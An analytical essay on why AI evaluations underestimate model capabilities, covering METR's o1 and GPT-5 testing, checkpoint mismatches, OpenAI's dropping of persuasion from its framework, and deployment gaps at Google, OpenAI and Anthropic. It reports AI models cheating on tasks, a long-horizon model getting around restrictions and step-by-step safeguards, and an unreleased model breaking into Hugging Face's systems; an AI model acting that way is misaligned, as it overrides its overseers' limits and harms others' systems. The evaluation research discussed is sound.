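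In METR's basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than models that were already public. It struggled to use tools and respond to the results, although it seemed better than other models at making plans and writing code in a single step. METR then adapted the scaffold to these strengths by having o1-preview advise other models and having the agent choose among several options at each step. With these changes, o1-preview did about as well as the best public model METR had tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had done in the basic scaffold. The changes had smaller and mixed effects on other models. If METR had stopped after its first attempt, it would have reported that o1-preview was a weaker agent than its competitors.

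METR concluded that the models were no more capable than the best public model, but said it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". A little work on the scaffold had raised scores considerably. Many of the remaining failures looked fixable, and METR thought that only a small proportion of o1-preview's failures reflected fundamental limitations. The agent made some progress on two of seven difficult AI research tasks, but problems with the speed of OpenAI's service made comparisons with other models imprecise.

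The full o1 model followed in December. In its system card, OpenAI (2024) reports that METR tested an earlier checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. With a tailored scaffold, o1 performed about as well as people who had two hours for each task. METR estimated that around 70% of the remaining failures were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. METR could not easily fix these tool-use failures because OpenAI had not told it which tool-calling formats were used in training.

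METR (2024) advises evaluators to deal with every spurious failure in a test. They can fix the problem and rerun the task, correct the individual failure by hand, or count the run as a success. If there is no obvious fix, they should make a good-faith effort to improve the agent on separate practice tasks and then let the remaining failures stand. METR's own work on o1 fell well short of this standard.

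When many failures are spurious, a test score can be far below what an agent could achieve. Suppose an agent completes 40 tasks out of 100 and 42 of its 60 failures (70%) are spurious. If testers could fix half of the 42 and the agent then succeeded on those tasks, its score would rise from 40% to 61%. If they could fix all of them, it would reach 82%. A METR researcher later said that the category was broad and that with earlier models a small amount of effort had fixed about half of such problems. That makes 61% the more realistic figure, and even that may be too high, because an agent that gets past one problem can still fail at the next.

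METR published its full report on o1 on 31 January 2025, eight weeks after the model's release. Its work on GPT-5 went better, and the report came out on 7 August 2025, the day OpenAI released the model. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions, which made METR more confident that the measured capabilities were not misleading. Missing information had caused some of the problems with o1, and developers can often supply such information easily.

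The American and British governments' AI safety institutes also tested a version of o1, and they call their findings a preliminary, partial assessment of the model at one point in time (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). OpenAI says that its own risk tests are "a lower bound for potential risks", because more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or different scaffolds might reveal more than these tests did.

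### The model tested and the model released

Careful tests take weeks, and developers usually keep improving the model in the meantime. Unless they stop work on it or repeat the tests at the end, they release a model that differs from the one they tested.

In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, the blogger thezvi complained that OpenAI had tested an earlier version of o1 without making that clear. In many of the card's tests, the model labelled o1 scored lower than o1-preview, the model it was replacing. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon explained publicly that the company had run some of the tests on an earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well. Roon was "not entirely sure why we did not communicate this better". The blogger also objected that the card seemed to leave out o1 pro, another version that OpenAI was offering.

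According to the web version of the card, OpenAI ran its risk tests on a "near-final" checkpoint and many of its other safety tests, such as whether the model refused harmful requests, on the version it released on 5 December. It decided that the risk results still applied because the underlying model was the same and the later changes were incremental, mainly improvements in following instructions and producing the right format.

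OpenAI's results cast doubt on this reasoning. One of its tests uses exercises from hacking competitions, in which the model has to find a piece of text hidden in a vulnerable computer system. With 12 attempts at each exercise, the near-final o1 solved 46% of the high-school-level exercises and 13% of the college-level ones, compared with 50% and 25% for o1-preview. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to o1-preview being better at following instructions. It then improved o1's ability to follow instructions but kept the old results.

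According to the September card, the near-final version of o1-preview solved 26.7% of the high-school exercises and the final version solved 43.0%. On professional exercises, the score rose from 2.5% to 7.3%. OpenAI still judged the model's hacking risk to be low, and it doesn't use the high-school exercises in its risk ratings anyway. But a gain of 16 points so late in development shows that results from a near-final version can be a poor guide to the released one.

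Roon also argued that the risk tests are meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off its abilities, but that doesn't justify testing a weaker version. If the weaker version were dangerous, the stronger one very likely would be too, but a safe result is reassuring only if the weaker version is far below the thresholds, as Anthropic's employee also argued. To judge whether the margin was wide enough, OpenAI would need to know how much its final changes could add. It had rerun the hacking exercises on the final o1-preview in September, so it could probably have repeated at least the automated tests in December.

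### Tasks that are too short

Tests also go out of date as models improve. When METR introduced its time-horizon measure in 2025, the best models could complete about half of the tasks that took a skilled person 50 minutes, so a test suite with very few tasks lasting more than a day was enough to measure them. In 2026, METR measured Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a suite of 228 tasks, only five of which would take a person 16 hours or longer.

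Five tasks are too few for a precise result. If a model completes three of them, its true success rate on tasks of that length could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%, at 95% confidence. Even if it completes all five, the true rate could be as low as 55%. The tester can say that the model can complete most of the shorter tasks, but has little idea how long a task has to be before the model starts to fail.

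How testers count cheating can make the result even less certain. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) describes a June 2026 evaluation. When METR counted attempts it had classified as cheating as failures, GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was 11.3 hours. When it counted them as successes, the estimate rose to more than 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable. Counting cheating as failure may hide an ability, because a model that takes a shortcut might also have been able to do the task honestly, while counting it as success credits the model with an ability it hasn't shown. Using longer tasks would not be enough to determine which estimate is closer to the truth.

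Long tasks are expensive to create, partly because METR's method depends on knowing how long they take people. Paying three experts $100 an hour to each attempt 50 tasks that take 40 hours would cost $600,000, not including the work of designing the tasks and checking the answers. METR found in 2025 that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, a test suite that takes seven months to build will be used on models with twice the time horizon of those it was designed for.

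### What OpenAI's tests missed in 2026

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. About two months earlier, OpenAI had announced that the model had disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. When the company gave some staff monitored access, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing pre-deployment tests had not revealed, and OpenAI paused access.

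The tests had mainly missed what the model would do if it kept going. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they hit a restriction. The new model often kept trying and sometimes found a way around it. OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. Many of its safeguards checked one action at a time, so they could let through every step of a plan that nobody would have approved as a whole.

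Short tests can miss such behaviour. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing something unwanted at each step. In a test of 100 steps, the chance of seeing it is about 1%, and a tester who runs 20 such tests has an 82% chance of seeing nothing. In a single run of 10,000 steps, the chance of seeing it is 63%. Short tests could be even more misleading in practice, because a model that works for longer also has more time to find weaknesses in its surroundings.

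OpenAI's account is partly about what the model tends to do, which is different from what it can do, but the two are hard to test separately. On Harding and Sharadin's account, a model that gives up whenever it meets a restriction hasn't tried to get past it, so its failure is little evidence of whether it could. Greater persistence can therefore reveal an ability that earlier tests could not measure.

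OpenAI used the incidents to write new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reviews a whole run and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and it judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards over the next several weeks. This is the company's own assessment, based on a small number of cases.

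OpenAI concludes that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything a model will do, so developers should begin with limited, monitored use. Its experience supports doing this with its own staff. It gives weaker support for leaving the public to discover the remaining capabilities, although the o1 system card had also described monitoring community use as an important way to learn about a model's abilities. OpenAI could deal with the problems in 2026 because few people had access and it was monitoring the model. After a wide release, a company can still withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but it can't undo what people have already done with it.

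## How do an organisation's beliefs and incentives decide what it tests?

An AI company tends to test the abilities that software can score automatically, that its safety policy lists as hazards and that its leaders expect to find. Money can both encourage and discourage testing, because a high score helps to sell a model while a finding that the model is dangerous can delay its release. OpenAI's published policies show how automatic scoring and hazard lists shape its tests. It is harder to tell how much leaders' beliefs and money matter, because outsiders see executives' statements and test results but rarely the decisions that connect them. Reviewers have found many weak tests, but little evidence that anyone made them weak on purpose.

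### Answers that a program can mark

A team with a deadline has good reason to prefer tests that can be marked automatically. A program can check in seconds whether a sum is right or a piece of code works, but an expert usually has to read every answer when the task is legal strategy or advising a bereaved person. At ten minutes each, marking 1,000 answers takes 167 hours. Repeating this for ten versions of a model during development takes about 1,670 hours, roughly one person's working year.

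OpenAI has made this preference part of its policy. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which explains how the company tests for severe dangers, distinguishes automated "scalable evaluations" from "deep dives", such as laboratory studies and attacks by human experts. Every model the policy covers goes through the automated tests. If the scores stay below preset levels, an internal Safety Advisory Group may decide that no more testing is needed, although it can still ask for a deep dive. OpenAI says it now releases models more often and needs tests that can keep up. If the automated tests measure an ability badly, OpenAI may therefore not test that ability more thoroughly.

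Companies' published results can be similarly one-sided. According to *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025), Google DeepMind mentioned open-ended attempts by experts to get dangerous biological help from Gemini 2.5 Pro, but shared results only from six multiple-choice tests.

It is less certain that testers measure coding and mathematics more than other abilities. Many of the best-known public tests cover these subjects, but companies' private tests may differ, and academic research does. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 18,574 papers that tested language models. About a third of them (6,108) were about medicine, and a much smaller share were about coding. Mathematics was not a separate category. Medicine has plenty of exam questions with answer keys, so ease of marking may matter there too, but doctors also have an obvious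 reason to test models in their own field.

### How persuasion dropped off OpenAI's list

A safety policy usually lists the hazards that a company will test for before release. Somebody then has to write tests for the listed abilities, set thresholds and report the results. Other abilities get tested only if someone is curious and has the time.

OpenAI tracked four hazards in the first version of its framework: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats; persuasion; and model autonomy. In the version of 15 April 2025, it tracked biological and chemical abilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It also added a list of "research categories" for abilities that it wants to study but that don't yet qualify for tracking. This second list includes nuclear and radiological threats and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in a test), but persuasion is on neither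 list.

To qualify for tracking, a danger must meet five criteria:

- There is a plausible way for the ability to cause severe harm.
- Tests can measure the ability.
- The harm would be severe, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Nobody could have caused the same harm, at that scale or cost, with the tools available in 2021.
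- The harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

OpenAI writes that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but doesn't say which criteria they fail. It does stress its definition of severe harm, and adds that many of the problems need society-wide solutions. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company says it will deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. OpenAI gave up a commitment to assess persuasion before release, but it says it will keep studying how persuasive its models are.

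The exclusion is defensible if severe harm means thousands of deaths, because a model that helped swing an election might do great damage without meeting that definition. But OpenAI chose the definition, and a different one would have led to a different list.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, report mixed reactions to the change. Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called it a mistake and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a trend of companies downgrading risks just as their models approach them. An anonymous AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI thought the change reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release and its dangers are less clear-cut than those of help with a weapon. None of them had first-hand evidence of how OpenAI made the decision.

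Fourteen months later, researchers from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute showed that persuasion can be measured. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) describes four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. AI systems were reliably more persuasive than the human experts, who included champion debaters and professional canvassers, even when the experts chose their topics, did research in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses. In the last experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as canvassers from a fundraising firm at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

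The AI's advantage seems to have come from providing more information quickly. When the researchers limited it to human reply speed and message length, coached experts could match it. A tester who set such limits to make the contest fair could therefore have missed the advantage the AI has in ordinary use.

The study weakens any argument that persuasion can't be tested, but it also shows that a good test takes a lot of work. A developer couldn't repeat nearly 19,000 conversations for every new version of a model. The study doesn't show that persuasion meets OpenAI's standard for severe harm, since giving money to a children's charity is harmless and all the conversations were in text. Developers could still run a smaller test before major releases, and without one, they won't notice when a new model is much more persuasive than the last.

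OpenAI has since listed "harmful manipulation" alongside cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, a far lower bar than in the *Preparedness Framework*. It sets out capability tiers for the other three hazards but not for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The rules appear to have led OpenAI to list the hazard again, but not to commit to testing for it.

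William Ocasio's attention-based view of the firm, set out in 1997, helps explain why it matters which abilities a company lists for testing. Ocasio argued that a firm's decisions depend on which issues its decision-makers attend to, and that its rules, job descriptions, meetings and budgets largely determine which issues those are. Applied to AI companies, his theory predicts that they will test abilities that have been assigned a team, a threshold and a deadline, and neglect those that fall between teams, even if testing them would cost little. OpenAI's models were no less persuasive on 16 April 2025 than they had been two days earlier, but the company's framework no longer required anyone to report on persuasion. This policy change is documented, but OpenAI has not published how its testing changed as a result, so any reduction is an inference.

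### What leaders expect to find

People who think language models have almost reached their limits have little reason to spend a month searching for hidden abilities. In May 2024 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, advised students who wanted to build the next generation of AI systems not to work on language models. Jack Clark of Anthropic, by contrast, had written in November 2022 that models were far more capable than people thought.

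Stein-Perlman reports that when other researchers repeated some of Meta's cybersecurity tests with better elicitation, performance on one set rose from 5% to 100%. There is no public evidence that LeCun's opinions about language models affected Meta's tests, and a rushed team that believed in language models could have tested them just as poorly.

Leaders also disagree about whether scaffolds are worth building. In a podcast interview in April 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, advised start-ups to assume that models would keep improving, and warned that OpenAI would crush companies whose products only made up for the weaknesses of current models. This is sensible business advice, because a scaffold that takes two months to build may be useful for only two more before a new model makes it unnecessary. The argument is much weaker for safety tests, because anyone who wants to misuse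 a current model can build a scaffold for it now.

A year after Altman's interview, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* called for safety tests with the "best presently-available scaffolds". Altman's doubts about scaffolds as a business evidently didn't stop the company from requiring them in these tests, so his remarks are poor evidence of how OpenAI tests its models. LeCun's remarks may be equally poor evidence about Meta.

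The rules about which models to test are better evidence of the role of expectations. The OpenAI framework applies to every frontier model (one of the most advanced) that the company plans to release. It covers an incremental update only if the update brings an "unexpectedly significant" increase in capability. A fine-tuned version of a model that was below the danger thresholds ordinarily needs no further safety measures unless there is reason to believe it has become much more capable. This is partly circular, since testing the new version is one of the main ways to find out whether it has.

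Rules like these save a lot of work, and most small updates are probably harmless. But Greenblatt and colleagues found with their password-locked models that fine-tuning on a few good examples can unlock an ability the original model didn't show. Goldman and Kahn report that Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, criticised the company for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models. They also note that OpenAI had just released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because it did not consider the model to be at the frontier. OpenAI may well have been right about GPT-4.1, but readers couldn't check without a report.

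### High scores and costly findings

Companies want their models to score well in public comparisons. *Asterisk* magazine's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives the example of PaLM, a Google language model. Anyone who trusted the announcement would have overrated PaLM, which most people now consider worse for most purposes than the earlier GPT-3.5. One important reason is that asking a model to reason step by step usually improves its performance, but often made PaLM's worse. The article adds that exaggerated claims aren't necessarily deliberate, since it is hard to know how well a model performs.

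A high score on a test for dangerous abilities can delay a model's release or halt its development. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model that reaches the "High" level needs strong safeguards before release. If it reaches "Critical", the company must stop developing it until adequate safeguards are worked out. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it couldn't rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for its then-unreleased model GPT-6 Astra. It paused any work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements (Help Net Security, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities*, 2026).

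OpenAI then stopped one type of training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published that November, that it had also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and that its new safety requirements were slowing releases. These delays did not all result from the tests on Astra. Another unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI said it was tightening its standards generally.

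These consequences give a company a reason not to test too thoroughly. But OpenAI did test, and it published a result that delayed its own product. This is only limited evidence against the idea that companies routinely suppress such findings, because the break-in had already drawn attention to OpenAI and hiding the result would have been risky. The example also doesn't cover tests that a company never runs, which leave no result to suppress and no announcement for outsiders to notice.

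A developer's incentive to avoid testing an ability probably depends on the ability. Skill at finding software vulnerabilities is closely related to skill at programming, which companies advertise, so a developer can't easily promote one and claim to know nothing of the other. But few legitimate customers would pay for help with biological weapons. If commercial incentives distort testing, elicitation should be weaker in biology than in cybersecurity. Nobody outside the companies has enough information to make that comparison properly.

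Competition adds to the pressure. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It promises to do so only if this doesn't meaningfully increase overall risk, to announce the change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic, told Goldman and Kahn that competitive pressure is what really governs the company's decisions. OpenAI's policy shows that it considers its rivals when it chooses safeguards, but the policy covers what the company does after it finds a danger and doesn't address how hard it looks for one.

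### What reviewers found in companies' reports

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, published a sharply critical review of companies' safety tests. His main complaints were that companies didn't explain why their results showed that a model was safe, and that their elicitation was often poor.

His example of a missing explanation concerns OpenAI's model o3 and biological weapons. The model did well on one of the four tests OpenAI reported and matched or beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of giving beginners meaningful help with known biological threats, but concluded that o3 couldn't yet do so. It didn't say what result would have changed that conclusion. In cybersecurity, OpenAI's Deep Research agent solved 70% of a set of professional-level hacking exercises. The company judged that this score didn't show a dangerous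 level of skill, again without saying what score would.

Three of his cases show how much a test's set-up can matter:

| Test | Result with the weaker set-up | Result with the better set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Part of RE-Bench (AI research tasks), Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 0.21, by Anthropic | 0.51, by METR |
| Google DeepMind's test of AI research | about 0.15, scored on one attempt | about 0.72, scored on several attempts |
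| One set of Meta's cybersecurity tests | 5%, by Meta | 100%, by other researchers |

Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 on RE-Bench in Anthropic's set-up, 0.03 more than the previous model. METR's set-up had raised the previous model's score by 0.30. Anthropic said that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's. Stein-Perlman accepts that Anthropic may have had a good reason for the difference, but objects that it didn't give one.

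DeepMind's higher figure is realistic only if researchers can pick out the best of several attempts. Anthropic once planned to give its models ten attempts at each task, reasoning that a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved easily. It later reported results from single attempts on its AI research tasks.

Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked his examples of bad elicitation because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis. The examples prove that serious errors occur. His broader claim that reported abilities are generally substantially weaker than the true ones may be right, but the examples don't support it. None of the 13 comments under his post is presented as a company's reply, so the companies' side is missing there. He also doubts that better tests would have much effect on companies' decisions.

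Other audits suggest that outsiders often lack the information needed to judge a company's motives. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared companies' reports on chemical and biological tests with a reporting standard called STREAM, and recommended more openness where reporting was still limited. Redwood Research argues that developers overstate the reliability of their alignment assessments, which examine whether a model might misbehave. It thinks the tests of a model's ability to act covertly plausibly fail to draw out the model's full ability.

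### Academic researchers and outdated models

The *Frontier Lag* audit shows that university researchers also often test AI in ways that understate what it can do, even though they don't have to delay a product if they find a dangerous ability.

Gringras and Salahshoor compared the best model tested in each paper with the best one available at the time, using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into a single score. The median paper's model was 10.45 points behind. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the later, larger Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. The gap grew by about 4 points a year. In 810 of 8,775 papers from 2025, the best model tested was GPT-3.5 or older, but many of those 810 papers named the model only as "ChatGPT", so Gringras and Salahshoor had to guess the version.

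The size of the gap depends heavily on when researchers ran their tests, which most papers don't say. For papers without a date, the audit generally used 180 days before publication. The median gap was only 3.52 points in the 746 papers with a usable date. Researchers who record their dates may choose models more carefully, or 180 days may be too short. Assuming a full year's delay lowers the median across all papers to 3.83, close to the figure for the dated papers, while assuming no delay raises it to 14.84. There is strong evidence that researchers usually test weaker models than the best available, but the true gap may be well below 10.45.

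Papers also often leave out how the model was set up. Only 21.2% of the full papers on models with a reasoning mode reported whether it was switched on, and only 5.6% of those on models that could use tools reported whether the model had access to any. Even so, about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about AI in general. A doctor who reads that "AI" fails at a diagnosis may not realise that the researchers tested a cheap model without tools.

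The audit doesn't establish why researchers test weaker models. Gringras and Salahshoor mention slow publication, cost and limited access as possible reasons, but they didn't measure their effects. They did check whether papers with negative conclusions about AI used more outdated models. After adjusting for subject and year, they found no detectable link. The estimated difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. If sceptical researchers were choosing weak models to make AI look bad, the negative papers should have used clearly more outdated models.

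Researchers with no product to protect still produced a large gap, so weak tests don't require the motive that critics attribute to developers. But a professor's paper may cover an old model because the newest is expensive or because the journal took a year to publish it. A developer has its newest model from the start and pays only the running costs, so limited access is a poor excuse for its weak tests.

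### Neglect or intent?

Elicitation errors nearly always make a model look weaker, so a list of a company's errors will consist almost entirely of underestimates, whether or not anyone wanted low scores. Critics need other evidence to show intent, such as messages showing that staff knew of a better set-up and decided not to use it because the result might be inconvenient. The reviews by Stein-Perlman and the others include no such messages.

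Some of the companies' behaviour does not fit well with a plan to keep scores low. DeepMind recalculated its AI research result and published a score almost five times as high. Anthropic published a list of its lapses in 2024, including the missing elicitation techniques. A company that wanted to hide its models' abilities would have had good reason to avoid both disclosures. Limited time and attention explain these cases better, since people who make mistakes under pressure often correct them later.

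Incentives can still bias the results without any intent to deceive, because people check disappointing results more carefully than welcome ones. Suppose a company runs 20 tests for its advertising and 20 for dangerous abilities, and each has a 30% chance of containing a fault that lowers the score. That gives about six faults in each group. A low score disappoints staff in an advertising test but reassures them in a safety test. If they therefore find 90% of the faults in the advertising tests but only 20% in the safety tests, about 0.6 faults will remain in the advertising tests and 4.8 in the safety tests, eight times as many.

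OpenAI had a commercial reason to investigate its poor ARC-AGI-3 score, and its decision to do so is consistent with the idea that incentives influence what an organisation tests. It is not known whether the company puts as much effort into examining low scores on its tests for dangerous abilities. Comparing the hours its staff spend on each would be a direct way to find out.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described another way honest people can come to accept bad practice. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. A rubber seal failed, and all seven people on board died. Engineers had seen damage to the seals on earlier flights, but each time the shuttle returned safely, they became more confident that the damage was an acceptable risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. She concluded that managers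 hadn't knowingly broken the rules to keep to their schedule, because by then the risk was officially acceptable.

Vaughan's theory predicts that a weak test will become standard practice if several models pass it and nothing visibly goes wrong after their release. Staff would no longer see the test as weak, so they wouldn't try to hide its weakness. Ocasio's theory mainly explains why a company never tests some abilities, while Vaughan's explains why it might keep using a test it once knew was inadequate.

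One case from Stein-Perlman's review fits Vaughan's prediction. In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic said that its version of LAB-Bench, a set of biology questions, could no longer rule out dangerous abilities because models had become too good at it. For Claude 4, Anthropic said only that the models were below the threshold, without repeating or acknowledging the earlier warning. Stein-Perlman accepts that some such changes may be justified. A single omission also doesn't establish a trend, which would require several successive reports in which the same test became easier to pass or its warnings disappeared.

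The theory also suggests that standards will tighten after a visible failure, when people can no longer regard the old practice as normal. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* a month after the Hugging Face break-in. But a company that had been cutting corners deliberately would probably have tightened its rules after the break-in too, so the rewrite is consistent with both explanations.

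## Why do developers and users leave known capabilities unused?

Developers hold back known abilities because people might misuse them, they cost too much to run, they fail too often, or releasing them could bring legal trouble or hurt an existing business. They also leave abilities unused without deciding to, usually because they designed their products for weaker models. Some users don't know what a model can do, while others have good reason to think it doesn't suit their work. OpenAI's widely quoted usage figures don't distinguish between these two groups.

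### Restraint or neglect?

A company that deliberately withholds an ability usually leaves some record, such as a public statement or a restriction that users can see. If nobody thought of building a product that used the ability, the only evidence may be what people remember later. Companies also have a reason to describe neglect as caution, which sounds better. An explanation given before a rival succeeds with the ability is therefore more reliable than one given afterwards.

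One reason is the cost of running the model. One Useful Thing's *The twilight of the chatbots* describes a test by Epoch AI in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 worked alone for 14 hours and built a software package that would have taken human engineers 2 to 17 weeks. The tokens cost $251, which is far less than weeks of an engineer's pay but more than a customer on a $20-a-month plan pays in a year. A company could therefore have good reason to leave such work out of its cheaper subscriptions, even if it knows its model can do it.

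### Google's chatbots before ChatGPT

In January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT, Google announced Meena, a chatbot that could talk about nearly anything. *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything* (Adiwardana and Luong, 2020) reports that crowd workers judged whether each of its replies made sense and was specific to the conversation. ("I don't know" makes sense as a reply to almost any question, but it isn't specific.) Meena averaged 79% across the two scores, and people averaged 86%. Google decided against a public demonstration because of problems with safety and bias, though it said it might share the model with researchers in the following months.

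The workers were supposed to mark down replies that seemed factually wrong, but they could only use common sense to judge, and Adiwardana and Luong left a separate measure of factual accuracy for later research. Google therefore knew in 2020 that its chatbot could hold a conversation, but it had little reason from this test to think people could rely on the answers.

Google was still holding back its chatbot LaMDA when ChatGPT came out. At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether the company had missed its chance. According to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, which cites CNBC, chief executive Sundar Pichai and AI head Jeff Dean replied that Google had to move conservatively because of its size and the "reputational risk". They worried that a chatbot would give answers that sounded right but were seriously wrong and, according to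 Gizmodo, that its mistakes could damage trust in Google's other products. A start-up has much less to lose than a search engine that people trust. If such a search engine gave a billion chatbot answers a day and 1% were wrong, it would give ten million wrong answers a day.

Outsiders suggested other motives. TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times* cites Morgan Stanley analyst Brian Nowak on the fear that language models would take market share from Google and disrupt its position as people's entry point to the internet. Google earns most of its money from search advertising, so it might well hesitate to release a product that replaces searching. But Nowak was describing a threat to Google's future, and Pichai and Dean did not give it as their reason. Curry (2022), in *Google SVP Cautions Against Launching AI Products Too Quickly*, warned that regulators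 might step in if companies were careless, but Curry is a journalist, so the warning is weak evidence that fear of regulation held Google back.

Google changed course quickly once it had a serious rival. At an antitrust trial in 2023, Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan testified that the company had been keeping its technology "behind the covers" while gradually developing it. The US Justice Department argued that this hesitation ended when Microsoft's deal with OpenAI became public (Fortune, 2023). Google then issued an internal "code red" to put generative AI into all its major products. The department was trying to win a case against Google, but the timing fits its argument. The risk of wrong answers can't have disappeared in a few weeks, but Google suddenly had much more to lose by waiting. Its managers may have been sincerely worried about safety but decided that this no longer justified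 the delay.

Pichai has since defended the delay. In October 2025 he gave OpenAI credit for releasing a chatbot first, NDTV reports. In an April 2026 podcast he said that Google had withheld its own over quality and safety, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). LatestLY's *Sundar Pichai Defends Google's AI Strategy, Says Product Safety Prioritised Over Speed* reports from the same interview that the internal models had not had enough training on human feedback to meet Google's standards.

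Such training can greatly improve how well a model follows instructions, so Google may have had an unfinished chatbot in 2022 rather than a finished rival to ChatGPT. Pichai has an obvious interest in presenting the delay as a choice. The 2020 announcement supports his account on safety, because Google published it before ChatGPT existed and had no delay to justify. No comparable public record shows how much the threat to search mattered.

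### GPT-4o's images

On 13 May 2024, OpenAI showed that its new model GPT‑4o could produce images as well as text. In one series, a robot typed two diary entries and tore the page in half, with the writing still legible. Customers could not yet make such images. OpenAI said in *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) that it would spend the coming "weeks and months" on the technical infrastructure, usability and safety needed to release the model's other kinds of output. It added GPT‑4o's image generation to ChatGPT on 25 March 2025, 316 days after the announcement. Willison noted in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* that Google's Gemini had offered this feature first.

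OpenAI had given its reasons in advance, and the release provided some evidence for each. Infrastructure was a problem. An image often took up to a minute to make, according to OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025). The launch was meant to include free users, but a day later Altman postponed their access because demand was much higher than expected (post reproduced in Tom's Guide, *ChatGPT's new image generator is now 'delayed for a while'*, 2025). On safety, OpenAI published an addendum to GPT-4o's system card about the new risks. It also blocked sexual deepfakes, marked every image as coming from GPT-4o and trained a separate reasoning model to apply its safety rules.

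The work on usability changed the model itself. ETCentric's *OpenAI Delivers Native GPT-4o Image Generator to ChatGPT* (2025) cites a Wall Street Journal report that human trainers had spent a year pointing out typos and malformed hands and faces in AI-generated images. If so, they started around March 2024, before the public demonstration, and did most of their work after it.

The model that OpenAI demonstrated was therefore probably worse at making images than the one it released. Readers can learn little about how often a model fails from a few pictures in an announcement. The ten-month wait was partly a deployment gap and partly ordinary development of an ability that didn't yet work well enough. Outsiders can see that OpenAI did all three kinds of work, but they can't tell how long each took or whether the company prioritized other products.

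### Claude Code and "product overhang"

Boris Cherny joined Anthropic at the end of 2024 to build prototypes of possible products. In a talk reported in Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic* (2026), he recalled a sense of "product overhang", meaning that models could already do far more than existing tools allowed. Within a month he had an early version of what became Claude Code, a small program that let Claude write and change code from a terminal, the text window where programmers type commands.

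Cherny says nobody asked him to build Claude Code. In an interview transcript on the website Versolexis, he explains that the model seemed ready for some kind of coding product, but no one had made one that used the ability. Anthropic's engineers adopted the tool so eagerly that Amodei asked whether Cherny was forcing them to use it, according to Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026). In a podcast transcript reposted in hoctroviet's *Claude Code*, Cat Wu, who also worked on Claude Code, recalls that the chart of daily internal users was "vertical" for days, which persuaded the team to offer the tool to outsiders.

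By Cherny and Wu's account, nobody had decided to withhold a coding agent, so the gap came from neglect. But they are describing their own success from memory, and people who thought a model was ready but built a product that failed are seldom invited to give talks about it. Anthropic's internal usage data would be better evidence, but the company has not published enough of it for outsiders to check their account.

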